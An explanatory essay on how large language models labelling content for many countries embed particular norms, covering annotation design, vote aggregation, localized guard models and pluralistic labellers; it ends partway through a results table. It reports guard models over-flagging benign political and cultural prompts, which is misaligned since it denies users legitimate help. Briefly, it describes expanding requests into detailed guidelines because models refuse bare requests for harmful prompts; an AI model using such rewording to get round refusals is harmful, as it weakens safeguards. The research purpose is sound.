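# Whose norms should a language model apply when it labels data for many countries?

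## How norms enter a labelling pipeline

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning categories or scores to items such as social media posts, comments and photographs. Platforms use the labels to decide what to remove, AI developers use them to train and test models, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse circulates online. A labelling pipeline is the series of steps that produces the labels: collecting the items, defining the categories, writing instructions, finding labellers (people or models), gathering their answers and choosing a final label for each item.

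For years, most labellers were people, many of them crowd workers paid a small sum per item on a website. A developer could train a classifier on their answers and use it to label most of the data, but each new task or major policy change required thousands of new human labels. A large language model needs only a written instruction, which can be edited to change the task, and it can label posts in many languages. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) attribute the move from crowds to models to scale and cost. They also describe an arrangement in which the model proposes a label and a person checks it. The risk is that the checker accepts a plausible label without examining it closely.

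One model can label posts from fifty countries in an afternoon, applying the same standard to all of them, without anyone having deliberately chosen that standard.

### A post about a king

Suppose a user posts a photograph of their country's reigning king with the words "A parasite. He has lived off us all his life and done nothing." The post doesn't threaten the king or accuse him of a specific crime.

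Under Article 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code, anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, queen, heir-apparent or regent faces three to fifteen years in prison, according to the English translation by Justice in Translation (2024), a University of Wisconsin series. Thai courts apply the article to online posts by both ordinary users and politicians. One man got 18 months for a comment in a private Facebook group about the monarchy, and would have got three years had he not confessed, according to The Straits Times' *Thai court jails man for 18 months over royal Facebook comment*. An appeals court upheld opposition lawmaker Rukchanok Srinork's conviction for a post on X but halved her six-year sentence, according to The Straits Times' *Thai appeal court halves jail term of lawmaker convicted of royal insult*.

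In Belgium, the same words about the Belgian king are political speech. An 1847 law used to punish insults to the king with six months to three years in prison. In October 2021, the Constitutional Court ruled that this law violated freedom of expression because it protected the king's reputation more than other people's and met no pressing social need (*Persbericht arrest 157/2021*, 2021).

A Spanish court sentenced the rapper Valtònyc to prison over songs that, among other things, insulted the Spanish king. He fled to Belgium, another member of the European Union, which could extradite him only if his acts were also crimes there. *Case of J.M.A (Valtònyc)* (2024), an analysis by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression project, reports that the Belgian court counted criticism of a king as political debate, even when it shocks or offends, so long as it does not incite violence or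 amount to hate speech, and that Belgium refused the extradition.

Belgian kings have some protection. The justice minister's draft of a new criminal code kept an offence of lese-majesty but required intent to defame and dropped the prison term, which put the king on the same footing as anyone else, according to Belga News Agency's *Lese-majesty will no longer lead to jail sentence in Belgium*. The new code took effect on 1 September 2026, according to EMN Belgium's *New Criminal Code enters into force in Belgium*.

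A country's law is also a poor guide to what its people think. During the Thai protests of 2020 and 2021, a student group at Thammasat University demanded the repeal of Article 112. The Constitutional Court of Thailand has defended the article as consistent with a constitution that protects the king as head of state. "The Thai norm" could mean the statute, the majority view or the view of either side, and anyone building a pipeline to apply it has to choose one.

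### Items, categories and the written rule

Engineers first collect posts, typically by searching with keyword lists or taking posts that users have reported. They then run filters that discard duplicates, spam and whatever another model scores as low quality. A keyword list of ethnic and sexual slurs will miss the parasite post in every language. Munir and colleagues call such filters "super-annotators", which is a fair name because dropping an item amounts to judging it before any person sees it. The collection also lacks posts that nobody dares to write. People who face prison for a comment presumably write fewer such comments, so a sample of Thai posts may contain few insults to the king, and a model trained on that sample will have few examples to learn from.

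Then someone draws up the categories. Deciding whether the parasite post is "hateful" is different from deciding whether it is "offensive", "unsafe" or "illegal", and if a scheme has no category for insults to a state institution, labellers must put the post in a neighbouring category or let it pass. A single category can also be defined in different ways. The Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab, counts as hate speech any language that dehumanises, derogates, attacks human dignity, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology. "Parasite" certainly derogates, and arguably dehumanises. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law the Belgian judges followed, considers whether an expression promotes, incites or justifies hatred based on intolerance, such as racism or xenophobia. Contempt for how one man earns his living hardly meets that test. Two careful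 annotators using these different definitions would label the post differently even if they agreed about the king.

The guideline, the document that explains how to apply the categories, settles cases that a definition leaves open, such as whether an insult counts for less when the target holds public office. In one lyric, Valtònyc wrote that the king had an appointment in the people's square with a noose around his neck. If the guideline doesn't cover whether a line like that is a threat or a figure of speech, the labeller decides.

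### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Dataset builders often don't decide how much room to give a labeller's personal view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) names the two options descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, the project asks annotators for their own view, such as whether they find a post about the king unacceptable. The resulting labels, like a survey, record what different people believe. In prescriptive annotation, the project asks annotators to set their view aside and apply a written rule, for example by judging whether the post meets the criteria in section 4. These labels encode one belief, that of whoever wrote the rule, and a model trained on them should apply that belief consistently.

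When two annotators disagree on a prescriptive task, either one of them misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the project team can correct the error or rewrite the rule. On a descriptive task, the disagreement may reflect a real difference of belief, which is what the task is meant to capture. It may also come from carelessness, and it is hard to tell which without a correct answer to compare against.

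The intended use of the labels should decide between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a content moderation system, since such a system has a policy to enforce. A researcher who wants to know how Thais and Belgians see royal insults needs descriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice open by giving annotators a thin definition and not telling them whether their personal views are welcome. The resulting labels don't give a usable picture of people's beliefs or reflect one belief applied consistently.

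Under prescriptive annotation, the norm in the labels depends less on the annotator's country. A Belgian who reads Thai could apply Article 112 to the parasite post and mark it a violation while thinking the article absurd. A Thai royalist could apply an American company's policy and let the post through. A dataset with Thai annotators therefore need not contain Thai norms, although annotators still use their own judgment on items the guidelines don't cover. The advantage of prescriptive annotation is that the rule is written down, so people can read it and object. Its weakness is that a small group usually writes the rule and may never have considered the views of people outside the group.

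### The reference pool

Human annotators still play a part when a model does the labelling. To check how well the model labels, a developer compares its output with human labels on a sample. The annotators who supplied those labels are the reference pool, the group whose answers count as correct when someone trains or checks a model.

Descriptive labels depend almost entirely on who is in the annotator pool. Röttger and colleagues point out that the builder must first say which population the labels should represent, and that capturing the spread of belief on each item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators from that population. Few projects pay for that many. Most use whoever is on the annotation platform, and Munir and colleagues list several ways this skews the result. Platforms designed for desktop computers exclude people who have only a phone. Workers who lose their pay when a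 client rejects an answer learn to guess what the client wants, so even labels from a pool with members in many countries may reflect the client's norm.

Recruiting Thai annotators to label the parasite post raises all of these problems. The Facebook group in which the convicted man commented has more than 2.2 million members and exists to discuss the monarchy. Annotators from that group and annotators from a royalist association would both be listed on a datasheet as "Thai annotators". Annotators from either group might also hesitate to tell a stranger, on the record, that an insult to the king is acceptable.

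### The prompt and the model's training

The prompt is the instruction sent to the model with each item, and it serves the same purpose as the guideline given to a person. Small changes in wording can produce a different question. "Is this post offensive?" doesn't specify who might take offence. "Would most adults in Thailand find this post offensive?" requires the model to predict Thai opinion. "Does this post break Thai law?" requires it to apply a statute, regardless of Thai opinion, and "Does this post attack people for their race, religion or nationality?" gives it a rule that mentions no country. The second prompt is an example of country conditioning, which means telling or showing a model which country's judgments to reproduce, through a prompt, examples or further training.

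The prompt has to specify whether "country" means that of a post's author, its subject or its readers. These can differ, as when someone in Brussels insults the Thai king in a post that people can read in Bangkok.

A human annotator who answers the first, unspecified prompt gives a personal view, but as a member of some population. A model belongs to no population, and it answers with its default norm, the standard it applies when its instructions name no country, group or policy. The model acquires this default in training. It first learns from a very large body of text, with whatever mix of languages and countries that text contains. Developers then adjust it using ratings of its answers from humans or another model, under guidelines the developers set. Those ratings come from an earlier labelling pipeline with its own items, rules and reference pool, and the person who now asks about the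 parasite post usually knows little about any of them. Munir and colleagues worry about a loop, since each generation of models can learn from labels that the previous one produced or approved.

### Turning several labels into one

When several people label the same item, the project needs a rule for combining their answers. The usual rule is majority voting, which treats the label with the most votes as correct and drops the others from the data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) lists averaging the scores and letting an expert decide as common alternatives.

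The mix of nationalities in an annotator pool can change the majority label even when opinion within each country stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of Thai annotators and 10 percent of Belgian ones would mark the parasite post unacceptable. If Thais make up a share *w* of a large pool, and Belgians the rest, the expected share of "unacceptable" votes is 0.8*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*). That exceeds one half when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 percent. A project with 60 Thais and 40 Belgians would therefore be expected to label the post unacceptable, and one with 50 of each to label it acceptable.

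Real projects rarely collect a hundred votes per item. In the Gab Hate Corpus, most posts have about three annotations, from a team of 18 people. If three annotators were drawn at random from a large pool that was half Thai and half Belgian, the majority would label the post "unacceptable" about 43 percent of the time, and two identical copies of it would get opposite labels about half the time. Davani and colleagues describe this inconsistency: two sentences with the same contested phrase go to different annotators and get different majority labels. A model trained on those sentences is given contradictory labels, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

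More elaborate methods can make the dissenters' position worse. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace a family of them to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has one hidden true label and that each annotator has a personal error rate. An algorithm estimates both together from the votes. This works well when an item does have one true label, as with a blurred photograph of a road sign. In a mostly Belgian pool, though, the method will treat a Thai annotator who consistently marks royal insults as unacceptable as prone to false alarms, and will give that annotator's "unacceptable" votes less weight on other posts too.

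A soft label stores the distribution of answers, which is lost in a majority vote. For the evenly mixed pool of Thais and Belgians, the label is 45 percent "unacceptable" and 55 percent "acceptable", and a model can train on those proportions directly. This is an improvement, but the label would be the same if Thais and Belgians were each split 45 to 55. Without a record of who gave each answer, nobody can tell from the label whether the two countries have opposite majorities or are both divided.

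A model can label each item in a single run, so there may be no votes to count. Running it ten times and taking the majority label reduces random variation in its output but doesn't add nine more points of view.

### Which humans?

Developers often justify using a model as a labeller by claiming that it agrees with humans. In the invented figures, a model that marks the parasite post acceptable agrees with 90 percent of Belgian annotators, 20 percent of Thai annotators and 55 percent of an evenly mixed pool. A developer could report any of these figures as agreement with humans, although all three describe the same output. No single label could match more than 55 percent of the mixed pool, so a modest score may reflect disagreement among the annotators more than the quality of the model.

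If the annotators were told to apply a set rule, high agreement with their labels shows that the model applies the rule much as they did, but not whether the rule suits anyone in Thailand or Belgium. A developer's claim of high agreement gives a reader in Bangkok no reason to trust the model's labels until the developer says who the annotators were, where they came from, what instructions they had and how their votes were combined into one label.

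A pipeline that has to label the parasite post in both countries could use one of three broad designs. A localized labeller is a model or configuration built for one country's norms. A Thai version built on Article 112 would label the post "unacceptable", and a Belgian version built on the 2021 ruling would label it "acceptable". A pluralistic model would return how each group would label the post, which on the figures above is "unacceptable" for 80 percent of Thais and 10 percent of Belgians. A neutral standard, one set of criteria meant to favour no country, would give the post the same label in both places. That label would be "acceptable" if the criteria covered only incitement to violence and hatred of groups.

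## A separate labeller for each country or region

Much of the recent work on localized labellers concerns guard models, classifiers that label another model's inputs or outputs as safe or harmful. A company can use one guard to block dangerous requests to its chatbot and another to block dangerous replies. The training data for most widely used guards is mainly in English. Teams in Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere argue that these general guards miss local abuse and block harmless local talk, so they have built local alternatives.

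### The case for building locally

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts, most of them from chatbot logs and PTT, a large bulletin board. The model missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts. About 69 percent of the misses were in a mock-innocent question format popular on Taiwanese forums. One missed prompt, which contained no slur or threat, was a question about how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they can marry. Another contained a Taiwanese Hokkien term for sex, written in Chinese characters that match its sound but not its meaning.

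Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, caught more but raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them over politics. It flagged a request to write a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president. The annotators considered the request ordinary civic discussion.

Translating English training data doesn't fix this. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built to flag unsafe text in Singlish, the local English mixed with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged. The classifier scored 80.3 out of 100 when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both. When the team added machine translations of the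 Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, the score on one Tamil test fell from 50.9 to 23.1. The team suspects that the translating model loses the toxicity or misses the context.

The builders also have a political argument. Chu and colleagues want regional communities to set their own safety standards "rather than accepting boundaries imposed by dominant languages". Someone in Bangkok who loses a post under a Thai rule can at least recognise the rule and argue about it with other Thais. If a foreign model applied its default norm instead, they may not be able to find out what the rule was.

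### Building SEA-Guard

The most ambitious of these projects is *SEA-Guard*, which Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues released in February 2026. The team, from AI Singapore, Google and the Thai institute VISTEC, wanted a guard model for Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore and Myanmar. It couldn't find enough native speakers to label training data on the scale it wanted, so models did nearly all the labelling.

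A program first picks a country, one of 53 topics (food, ghosts, elections, territorial disputes), one of eight kinds of request and an intended label. There are 8,904 possible combinations, and the program is more likely to pick those it has used least. A typical result is an instruction to write sensitive prompts that seek recommendations about religious food prohibitions in Singapore. A model then expands this instruction into a long guideline like one a human annotator would get. One reason for this step is that models often refuse a bare request to write harmful prompts but follow detailed instructions.

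Next, Gemma-SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter model adapted to the region, writes prompts as six personas: a foreigner in the country and locals of five generations, aged 6 to 79. It writes one prompt in English and one in a local language for each persona, which makes twelve for every combination. Even when neighbouring countries share a festival, advice that suits one can be wrong in the other. At Songkran, the new year, a Buddhist bathing rite comes at the start in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand. Four models then write replies to the prompts.

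A model also assigns the labels. It reasons through each item ten separate times and after each pass picks one of five steps, which carry the values Safe 0, Safe-Sensitive 0.25, Sensitive 0.5, Sensitive-Harmful 0.75 and Harmful 1. The item's score *h* is the average of the ten values. Below 0.33 the item becomes Safe, above 0.66 it becomes Harmful, and anything between becomes Sensitive. Suppose two passes end in Safe, three in Safe-Sensitive, three in Sensitive and two in Sensitive-Harmful. Then

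*h* = (2 × 0 + 3 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.375,

and the label is Sensitive. If one of the two Sensitive-Harmful passes had come out Safe-Sensitive, the score would be 0.325 and the label Safe.

The labelling method did better with ten passes than with one, scoring 82.7 rather than 79.8 for prompts on the team's own test. With ten passes, its scores also followed human severity ratings more closely, though all ten passes come from one model.

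Filters then remove samples whose assigned label differs from the intended one, or whose text seems to belong to another country. This leaves about a million samples per language. A last filter reduces that to about 870,000 by removing samples that a crude word-counting classifier can already label.

Finally, 32 native speakers read 100 samples each. They rated 79.5 percent as high quality, with correct labels and natural writing. Another 12.3 percent had correct labels but weaker writing, and 8.2 percent were poor on both counts. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched to Thai or English. Only two of the 32 readers were Thai, so they checked just 200 of about 870,000 Thai samples.

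### How well it works

The main test is *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which the same five researchers had published a few months earlier. Native speakers wrote its safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics. In a harder part, a model is asked to encourage things from lists of what one must not do in each country. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful items above safe ones. A perfect score is 100.

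In the results table, the largest SEA-Guard, with 12 billion parameters, scores 80.0 on prompts and 74.3 on replies (the text of the paper gives 79.5 and 75.2). The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma scores 78.0 and 60.5, and Qwen3Guard scores 74.6 and 72.8. ShieldGemma comes closest to SEA-Guard on prompts and Qwen3Guard comes closest on replies, but each is more than five points behind on the other measure. OpenAI's moderation service scores 66.9 on prompts.

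In 2025, Tasawong and colleagues tested several general models that had not been adapted as guards on the same items. On prompts, their published scores average 81.5 for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 80.5 for GPT-4o, both slightly above SEA-Guard. On replies, the two models score well below it, at 66.4 and 63.1. A guard has to run on every message, so there are good reasons to want a small one. But the prompt scores are weak evidence that SEA-Guard contains local norms that a large general model lacks.

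SEA-Guard also flags many prompts that the benchmark counts as safe. When a threshold turns its scores into yes-or-no decisions, the 12-billion-parameter version flags 56.4 percent of the safe English prompts in the benchmark's harder part, compared with 9.6 percent for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. On the prompts that native speakers wrote, SEA-Guard's rate is about 1 percent. Some of the false alarms in the harder part may be requests that local annotators couldn't agree on, because the benchmark counts contested prompts as safe. A company that used SEA-Guard at that threshold would still refuse many requests that plenty of local people find acceptable.

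### Country, language or region

LionGuard 2 covers one country, and TWGuard covers only Taiwan within the Mandarin-speaking world. NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) works by language instead. It adapted an English safety dataset into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese, and trained one guard on those eight languages and English.

| Labeller | Builders | Unit | Source of the training labels | Reported result |
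|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard | Tasawong and colleagues | Region of seven countries | A model in ten passes; 32 people checked a sample | 80.0 on local prompts, against 78.0 for ShieldGemma 27B |
| LionGuard 2 | Tan and colleagues | Country | Three general models, selected for agreement with six people | F1 of 88.1 on Singlish, against 69.6 for the next best |
| TWGuard | Chu and colleagues | Locale within a language | At least two people per item, after automatic screening | F1 of 96.5, against 67.6 before local training |
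| CultureGuard | Joshi and colleagues | Language | Four models, whose verdict must match the English original | Average F1 of 82.8, against 81.7 with translation alone |

These results can't be used to rank the four systems, because each team ran different tests, and most of the tests favour the team's own system. The four people who built LionGuard 2 also wrote the Singlish test in the table. On the harder English prompts about Singapore in SEA-SafeguardBench, LionGuard 2 scores 32.1 and SEA-Guard 52.2, although both are localized for Singapore. They learned different categories from different kinds of text. TWGuard's test items come from the same pool as its training data, which probably raises its score. Chu and colleagues had no second Taiwanese dataset to test it on. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, TWGuard's F1 was 64.5, better than the 53.8 reported for the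 model they started from.

Dividing labellers by language is easiest because translation tools already work that way, but Chu and colleagues give good reasons against it. They expect prompts about same-sex marriage to need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both. Even ordinary words can vary in meaning, such as *xífù*, which commonly means daughter-in-law in Taiwan and often means wife elsewhere. A single Arabic or Spanish labeller has to cover even more countries.

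A regional model has a related weakness. SEA-Guard's training data covers seven countries, but in use the model receives only the text and the question of whether it is safe, so only the wording can indicate the country. An English post that reads "our king is a parasite" and doesn't name the king gets the same label wherever people read it. The training pipeline assigns each item to the country the text seems most associated with, so a Filipino's joke about the Thai king would probably count as Thai, even if it was written for Filipinos.

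### The default norm behind local labels

If a general model writes the labels, they can reintroduce its default norm. SEA-Guard's labelling prompt names no country. It includes an instruction to use "cultural knowledge" and has the same criteria for all seven countries. Under those criteria, a prompt is harmful if it disrespects or attacks cultural beliefs or practices, which arguably decides the parasite post in the royalists' favour before anyone consults Thai people. Tasawong and colleagues chose not to build on existing guards because their safety policies are opaque and might introduce unknown biases. The same concern applies to the general model that labelled their data.

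CultureGuard is the clearest case of this problem because it uses no human annotators. One model picks out the English items that refer to a particular culture. A second, Mixtral, rewrites them in English for the target culture, and Google Translate translates them into the target language. For India, a request for another joke about Jews might become a request for a joke about Sardars (Sikh men). Four models then label the rewritten item, and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority label matches the original's.

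This check catches rewriting that accidentally makes a harmful item harmless. It also prevents any adapted item from carrying one label in English and another in Thai. Suppose the English set had a joke, labelled safe, that called a president a parasite, and Mixtral rewrote it to be about the Thai royal court. If the four models applied Thai law and voted unsafe, the pipeline would discard the joke. Adaptation can therefore change an item's names, foods and festivals, but not the norm used to label it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed categories may miss harms specific to a culture. Cultural adaptation raised their average by 1.1 points, and a much larger gain would be unlikely from a method that can change only surface details.

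Tan and colleagues took a better approach. They had six people and six models label the same items, then tested statistically whether each model agreed with the people well enough to replace one of them. The three models that did best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the training data. All three come from American companies, but they were chosen partly for their agreement with local people. Six people is a small sample, though, and good overall agreement can hide poor agreement on the few items where Singaporean and American norms differ.

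TWGuard relies on people for its unsafe labels, but American software screens the prompts first. Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service scored about 97,000 prompts, and annotators saw the 2,939 that the screening selected. The safe training examples come from prompts with low scores. A Taiwanese insult that neither service detects could therefore enter the data as safe without a Taiwanese reader seeing it.

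### Disagreement inside a country

Four annotators labelled each item in the harder part of SEA-SafeguardBench, and they disagreed more about cultural items than about generic ones. For example, some annotators labelled criticism of the Thai royal family safe and others labelled it unsafe. Tasawong and colleagues note that criticism, unlike insult, is legal in Thailand. They created the label "Sensitive" for items without a clear majority. Most datasets do less to record such disagreement.

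Existing guards, however, label text only as safe or harmful, so for scoring the team counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. If Thai annotators split evenly on the parasite post, it would count as safe when a user typed it and harmful when a chatbot wrote it. This is sensible because a chatbot can still answer a delicate request with care, but it is an engineering compromise that neither group of Thai annotators asked for.

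The other builders mostly remove disagreement. Tan and colleagues discarded every item on which their three models disagreed, because this gave better results than majority voting. Chu and colleagues had annotators discuss each disagreement until they agreed, and left out items marked "not sure" or outside the criteria, which removed 420 of the 2,009 PTT posts they had selected. Both choices give the classifier cleaner training examples, but they also remove many of the posts that divide the country. The finished labeller then has to extrapolate from easier posts when it labels similarly divisive ones.

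A country's own labeller can still serve its minorities poorly. LionGuard 2 is much weaker in Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages, than in Singlish. On all three Tamil tests that Tan and colleagues report, at least one general product scores higher. On one of them, Llama Guard 3 scores 87.6 and LionGuard 2 scores 71.5. The foreign model might serve Tamil-speaking Singaporeans better. The team could also build a Tamil labeller, and then perhaps separate ones for older and younger speakers, but each group would need its own annotators and have less data.

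### Who pays, and for how long

Local labellers get built for the places where somebody wants to fund them. A government agency built LionGuard 2 and limits the hosted service to government applications, though it has published the weights for research and public-interest use. A telephone company built TWGuard. SEA-Guard leaves out Khmer and Lao, the main languages of Cambodia and Laos, because, according to Tasawong and colleagues, no safety benchmarks exist in those languages. They say they can easily extend the model once benchmarks appear, but somebody has to fund the benchmarks first.

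Another option is a single guard model for many languages. Joshi and colleagues estimate that theirs supports more than 20, because it did about as well on languages absent from its training data as on those included. But their test data was adapted from English and had to keep the original labels, so a high score shows that the guard applies the original norm in new languages. It would therefore be of little use to someone who wanted data labelled by Cambodian norms.

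The labelling itself may be less expensive than it sounds. One version of TWGuard reached an F1 of 95.6 with only 1,078 training samples. Finding and checking enough material took more work. At least two annotators checked each of 2,939 items, making about 5,900 judgments, before the team turned to its generated examples. Repeating that for fifty countries would take nearly 300,000 judgments. At one a minute (a guess) and the $18 an hour that SEA-Guard's annotators earned, that would cost about $90,000. A large platform could easily afford this, but it would have more trouble finding usable local text and qualified annotators in all fifty countries. SEA-Guard's Burmese data suggests that models are a poor substitute where text is scarce.

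Separate labellers also need maintenance. Retraining LionGuard 2 takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama Guard for the same job took 16 hours on a specialised chip. But LionGuard 2 depends on an OpenAI service that converts text into numbers, and if OpenAI changes that service, the team may have to retrain and retest. New training runs also need new labels. The 2021 ruling on royal insults would have made a Belgian labeller out of date immediately, and slang changes much faster than constitutional law. Singapore's agency plans a system to monitor LionGuard 2 and retrain it as local requirements change. A platform with fifty labellers would need fifty test sets and people in each country who notice when a labeller is out of date. If the labellers apply different rules, a researcher who finds more hate speech in one country than in another can't easily tell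 whether the posts differ or only the labellers do.

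## One model that represents disagreement

A company that doesn't want to maintain fifty labellers could train one pluralistic model on labels from all fifty countries, provided it records who gave each label. The model would estimate how annotators in each country would label each post. A researcher comparing hate speech in two countries could then apply either country's estimates to both sets of posts.

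### The case for keeping disagreement

Majority labels make classifiers look better than they are. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite a test on toxic comments in which a classifier scored 0.95 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.5. The score fell to 0.73 when the scoring properly accounted for annotators outside the majority. They conclude that no classifier can satisfy every user, so somebody has to choose whose view it follows.

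Some of the disagreement might be carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for signs of this in HateXplain, a public set of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. On posts that split the workers between hateful and offensive, 73 percent of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words. They had apparently noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. Still, Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time, so a model that learns everyone's labels will learn some noise too.

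A majority vote can also override the people who know most about an insult. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Fleisig, Abebe and Klein point out that the group a post targets may be a small part of the annotator pool. If 5 percent of a pool is Burmese, every Burmese annotator could object to a slur against Burmese migrants without changing the label.

The engineering argument for a single model is that countries have a lot in common. The model can learn from all fifty what a threat or a slur looks like, and needs local labels only for the differences. Davani and colleagues tested a version of this idea on the 18 annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes, and their combined vote predicted the majority label with an F1 of 53.5. A single model with 18 outputs took 22 minutes and reached 59.5. An ordinary model trained on majority labels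 took about 20 minutes and reached 57.3. Davani and colleagues suggest that international platforms could use the shared design to follow local values without retraining a model for each culture. Their experiments covered individual annotators of English posts, so it is still a conjecture that the design would work for countries.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, mainly with chatbots in mind. Each would produce a different kind of labeller.

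The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. For the parasite post, the model would return both "acceptable" and "unacceptable", ideally with the reasons for each. That could help a human moderator, but a filter that must pass or block the post can't use it.

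Somebody also has to decide how much support an answer needs to count as reasonable. In the invented figures used earlier, 80 percent of Thais and 10 percent of Belgians find the parasite post unacceptable. With a minimum of 15 percent, the labeller would return both labels for Thailand and only "acceptable" for Belgium. Too low a minimum creates false balance, because the labeller lists a fringe view beside a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer, which makes the output more like a distribution. Some developers have built Overton-pluralistic systems by having one model summarise the answers of several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do the whole task.

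A steerable model takes a group as a second input and answers from that group's perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists alignment with particular cultures as a popular use. In a labelling pipeline, this amounts to country conditioning, where the same model labels the parasite post "unacceptable" when set to Thailand and "acceptable" when set to Belgium. Whether current models reproduce a group's labels accurately is an empirical question. Even if they did so perfectly, a single label for Thailand would leave out the 20 percent of Thais who disagree, a problem Sorensen and colleagues call flattening. They add that the builder must decide which perspectives to offer, since few people would want a hate speech labeller with a setting for white supremacists.

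A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the reference population does. A labeller matched to Thais would therefore mark the parasite post unacceptable on eight runs out of ten, so two users could post the same words and be treated differently. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. The obvious remedy is to have the labeller report the distribution of answers instead of sampling one. A chatbot may be a poor starting point, though, because Sorensen and colleagues' initial experiments suggest that the standard training that makes a model helpful also narrows its spread of answers.

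A pipeline for many countries probably needs to combine steering and distributions. The model would take a post and a country and return the share of people there who would choose each label. This preserves minority views within each country and leaves the final decision to a later step.

### How a model learns from separate annotators

The simplest method is to train on soft labels, which record the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and to penalize the model for departing from those proportions. A builder who wants estimates by country needs a separate soft label for each country.

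Davani and colleagues give each annotator a separate output in one model. A shared part of the model, the encoder, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. A small layer for each annotator, called a head, uses those numbers to predict that person's label. If annotator 7 labelled a post, training adjusts head 7 and the encoder to reduce the prediction error. The heads of people who didn't label the post stay the same. After training, every head can predict a label for any post, and a builder who knows the annotators' nationalities can average the predictions for Thai annotators separately from those for Belgian annotators.

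The variance of the heads' predictions shows how contested a post is. If a share *p* of the heads predict "hateful", the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.049 when the model's majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Davani and colleagues propose sending high-variance posts to human moderators.

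Giving each annotator a separate head works badly for people who have labelled little. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts labelled for emotion by 82 people, 29 annotators had contributed fewer than 1,000 labels each. The model with separate heads beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. With those 29 people removed, it did better on four, by small margins. Some datasets have thousands of annotators, so separate heads would also need a lot of computation. Xu and Jurgens instead represent each annotator as a list of numbers (an embedding) and learn how these interact with the text. This approach can handle thousands of people with few labels each.

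Jury learning, the method of Gordon and colleagues, builds on such embeddings. The builder sets the makeup of a jury, for example six Thais and six Belgians. The system randomly picks annotators who fit those seats, predicts how each would rate the post and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with new juries and reports the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision, so a builder could learn that one more Thai seat would get the post removed.

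Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries to decide whether comments were toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors as the original dataset's annotators. These juries changed the classification of 14 percent of the comments. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 on a five-step scale, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary classifier.

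Whoever picks the jury may not recognise the group under attack, or may pick jurors who share their own opinion. Fleisig and colleagues therefore automate the choice. One part of their system predicts which group a post targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. This makes sense for a slur against Burmese migrants, but it is less helpful for the parasite post because its target is one man, who is unlikely to be in the annotator pool.

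### Results on contested posts

The HateXplain study by Muhumuza and colleagues is a useful check on these hopes. They trained three versions of BERT, a much smaller and older language model than those behind today's chatbots. One version used majority labels, one used soft labels, and one had a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They tested all three on 1,892 posts. The annotators had disagreed on 950 of these, including 405 boundary cases that some called hateful, others called offensive and nobody called normal.

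| Percent | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Gap between the two (points) | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on boundary cases | 59.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
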